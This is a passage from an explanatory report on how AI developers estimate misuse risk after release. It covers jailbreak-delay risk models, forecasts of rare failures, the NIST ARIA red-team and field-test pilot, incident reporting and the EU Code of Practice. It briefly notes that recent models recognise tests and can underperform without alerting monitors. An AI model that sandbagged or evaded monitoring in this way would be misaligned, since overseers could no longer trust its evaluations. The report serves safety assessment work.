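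The developer then estimates how many novices would give up. Let a be the number of attempts in a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant available and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards affect the result by delaying progress. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and getting round the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r), then

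p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In an invented example, a novice needs 100 answers and asks for five a day, so an assistant without safeguards would supply them in 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days. Half of novices would persist for 20 days, but only one in 20 would persist for 60. Anyone who gets all 100 answers has a 10 per cent chance of success, and nobody succeeds earlier. Among 100 novices a year, the safeguards therefore reduce the expected number of successes from 5 to 0.5. If 0.2 would have succeeded without any assistant, the guarded assistant adds 0.3 successes a year. The developer multiplies this by the damage each success would do to get the expected yearly damage.

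This is much closer to the risk after release than an attack success rate is, because it includes how long attackers keep trying and what they could do without the model. It also addresses the assumption that nothing changes after release. The hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after release, lets the team buy jailbreaks on black markets, and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard suddenly appeared. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold because novices still needed time to use the answers, so a response within a month was fast enough.

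That result came from example settings, and the researchers call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It works poorly for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. It also assumes that time is the only thing the assistant changes, and that novices make the same requests in the same order however strong the safeguards are. Developers can choose cautious values to compensate, but values that are too cautious will cause false alarms.

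The safety case states nearly all six premises as separate claims and lists evidence for each. For several, the only evidence is "expert assessment". For the claim that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, the safety case relies partly on the judgement that models in 2025 could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would need new evidence for that today, since recent models recognise tests more often and can underperform on request without alerting monitors.

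### Forecasting failures on a larger scale

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send deployed models billions a day. To account for this difference, Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from each test prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour.

The method relies on a regularity among the most dangerous prompts. Let Q(n) be the success probability that one prompt in n meets or exceeds. When n is large, −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 works at least 0.1 per cent of the time and one in 1,000 works at least 1 per cent of the time. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it keeps falling by a third, one prompt in 10,000 will work at least 4.6 per cent of the time and one in 100,000 at least 13 per cent. A developer could therefore learn from testing 1,000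 prompts that a much larger number of users would probably find one that works fairly reliably.

Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test set and compared it with a simpler method that extrapolates from all the prompts. The simpler method underestimated the risk from the most dangerous prompt 72 per cent of the time, about twice as often as their method did. They also forecast the chance that a model would produce a particular harmful output at least once during a large deployment. Using 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

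A 20-fold error is still large, since it would mean the bank's 300 leaks could be anywhere from 15 to 6,000. The forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test sets, far short of billions, because checking larger forecasts would have cost too much. Most importantly, the researchers did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. Their method therefore helps account for the number of trials but does not make the other premises any more certain.

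They suggest applying it after release as well. A developer could track the highest probabilities among actual users' prompts and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue before a failure becomes likely. The forecast would then depend less on how well a test set imitates those prompts.

### Red teaming beside field testing

A more direct check is to compare red-team results with what happens to ordinary users of the same product. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began doing this in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with red teamers who tried to break the rules, and with field testers who used them for everyday tasks.

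The tasks were harmless substitutes for serious risks. A television guide had to avoid revealing plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. Each column covers a different application and task, so scores should be compared only within a column.

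| Score | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, overall | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, overall | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, overall | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Rule-breaking in red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Rule-breaking in field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Red teaming produced higher rule-breaking scores than field testing for all three applications, as one would expect when people are trying to break the rules. But the size of the difference varied, and the two scores were close for the travel planner, so no single ratio converts red-team scores into field scores.

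The television guide scored worse overall in field testing than in red teaming, although it broke fewer rules in field testing. The difference comes from the questionnaires. Field testers gave the guide middling marks for helpfulness and completeness, but their responses produced a score of zero for revealing spoilers. Red teamers answered different questions, mostly about their attacks. A red team looking for spoilers would have had little reason to report that the guide was not very useful.

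The fixed prompts were the least reliable guide. The meal planner scored 6.30 on them, more than twice its score in the field, but there were only eight prompts, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs with "the more raw, the better". Judging was difficult here too, and in 111 of 741 cases NIST's annotators couldn't tell whether a reply broke the rules.

These results come from a small pilot, and the field tests only partly resembled real use. NIST gave the field testers a scenario and a goal, in what its plan calls "pseudo-real world conditions", and none of them had to eat the meal or take the trip. The comparison still gives some indication of how often ordinary people encounter a failure, which red teaming alone cannot do.

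Others can use such comparisons only if the organisers publish them. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems during a two-day ARIA exercise in Virginia, but the US government did not release the results.

### Staged release and incident data

A developer can also test the premises by releasing a system in stages, giving access to a small group of users first and admitting more people as evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues list staged release among the ways to keep more options open if something goes wrong. It works for a model that the developer hosts, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

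The bank could offer its chatbot to a tenth of its customers for a month. If they held 100,000 conversations without a leak, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.003 per cent on the leak rate, a tenth of the bound from the test. But this assumes that the bank notices every leak. If it noticed only one in ten, the bound would return to 0.03 per cent. Few of the conversations would be hostile, so the bank would learn more about bad advice than about fraud. Criminals might also wait to attack until every customer had access.

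Incidents after release provide another check. If the bank's upper limit of three thefts a year is right and thefts happen independently, the probability of eight or more in one year is about 1 per cent. If eight customers lost money, the managers should conclude that at least one premise was false and look for it. A year without reported thefts would be weaker evidence, because victims may never learn how the fraudster knew their balance.

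Reliable incident data is scarce. Bengio and colleagues write that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to assess how well current practices reduce risk. Several jurisdictions have introduced reporting rules, but these are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Such reports give the number of incidents, but calculating a rate also requires the number of attempts, which usually only the company can estimate.

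### What officials conclude and require

Bengio and colleagues write that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They give three reasons: many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure, good results on them do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

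On red teaming, they warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss faults, especially when their access or resources are limited. They also report that when a developer decides before release that a risk is acceptable, there is no established way to check that decision.

The European Commission tried to define good evidence in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists red teaming as one example of an evaluation method, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. Companies that sign agree to evaluations that are valid both within the test and outside it, and that others can reproduce.

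Many of the code's requirements correspond to the six premises. Companies must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Their testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the criminals in the relevant scenario, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. Companies must also minimise the risk that a model deceives them during a test, try to break their own safeguards, and consider how likely those safeguards are to weaken later. The code is least specific about whether attacks judged successful correspond to actual harm, but it does require companies to explain how they scored each evaluation and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs.

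Companies must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must also add a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities and for how accurate similar past assessments were. Allowing for past accuracy will be hard until someone has compared many assessments with what happened afterwards.

The code also calls for independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, twice as long as the bank's specialists had.

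Signing the code does not prove that a company is safe, and under the code's own terms, even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. It also applies to few companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. The chapter covers those developers' models, not the products other companies build with them. The developer of the bank's model may therefore have to consider how customers will use it, but the code does not require anyone to test the balance look-up.
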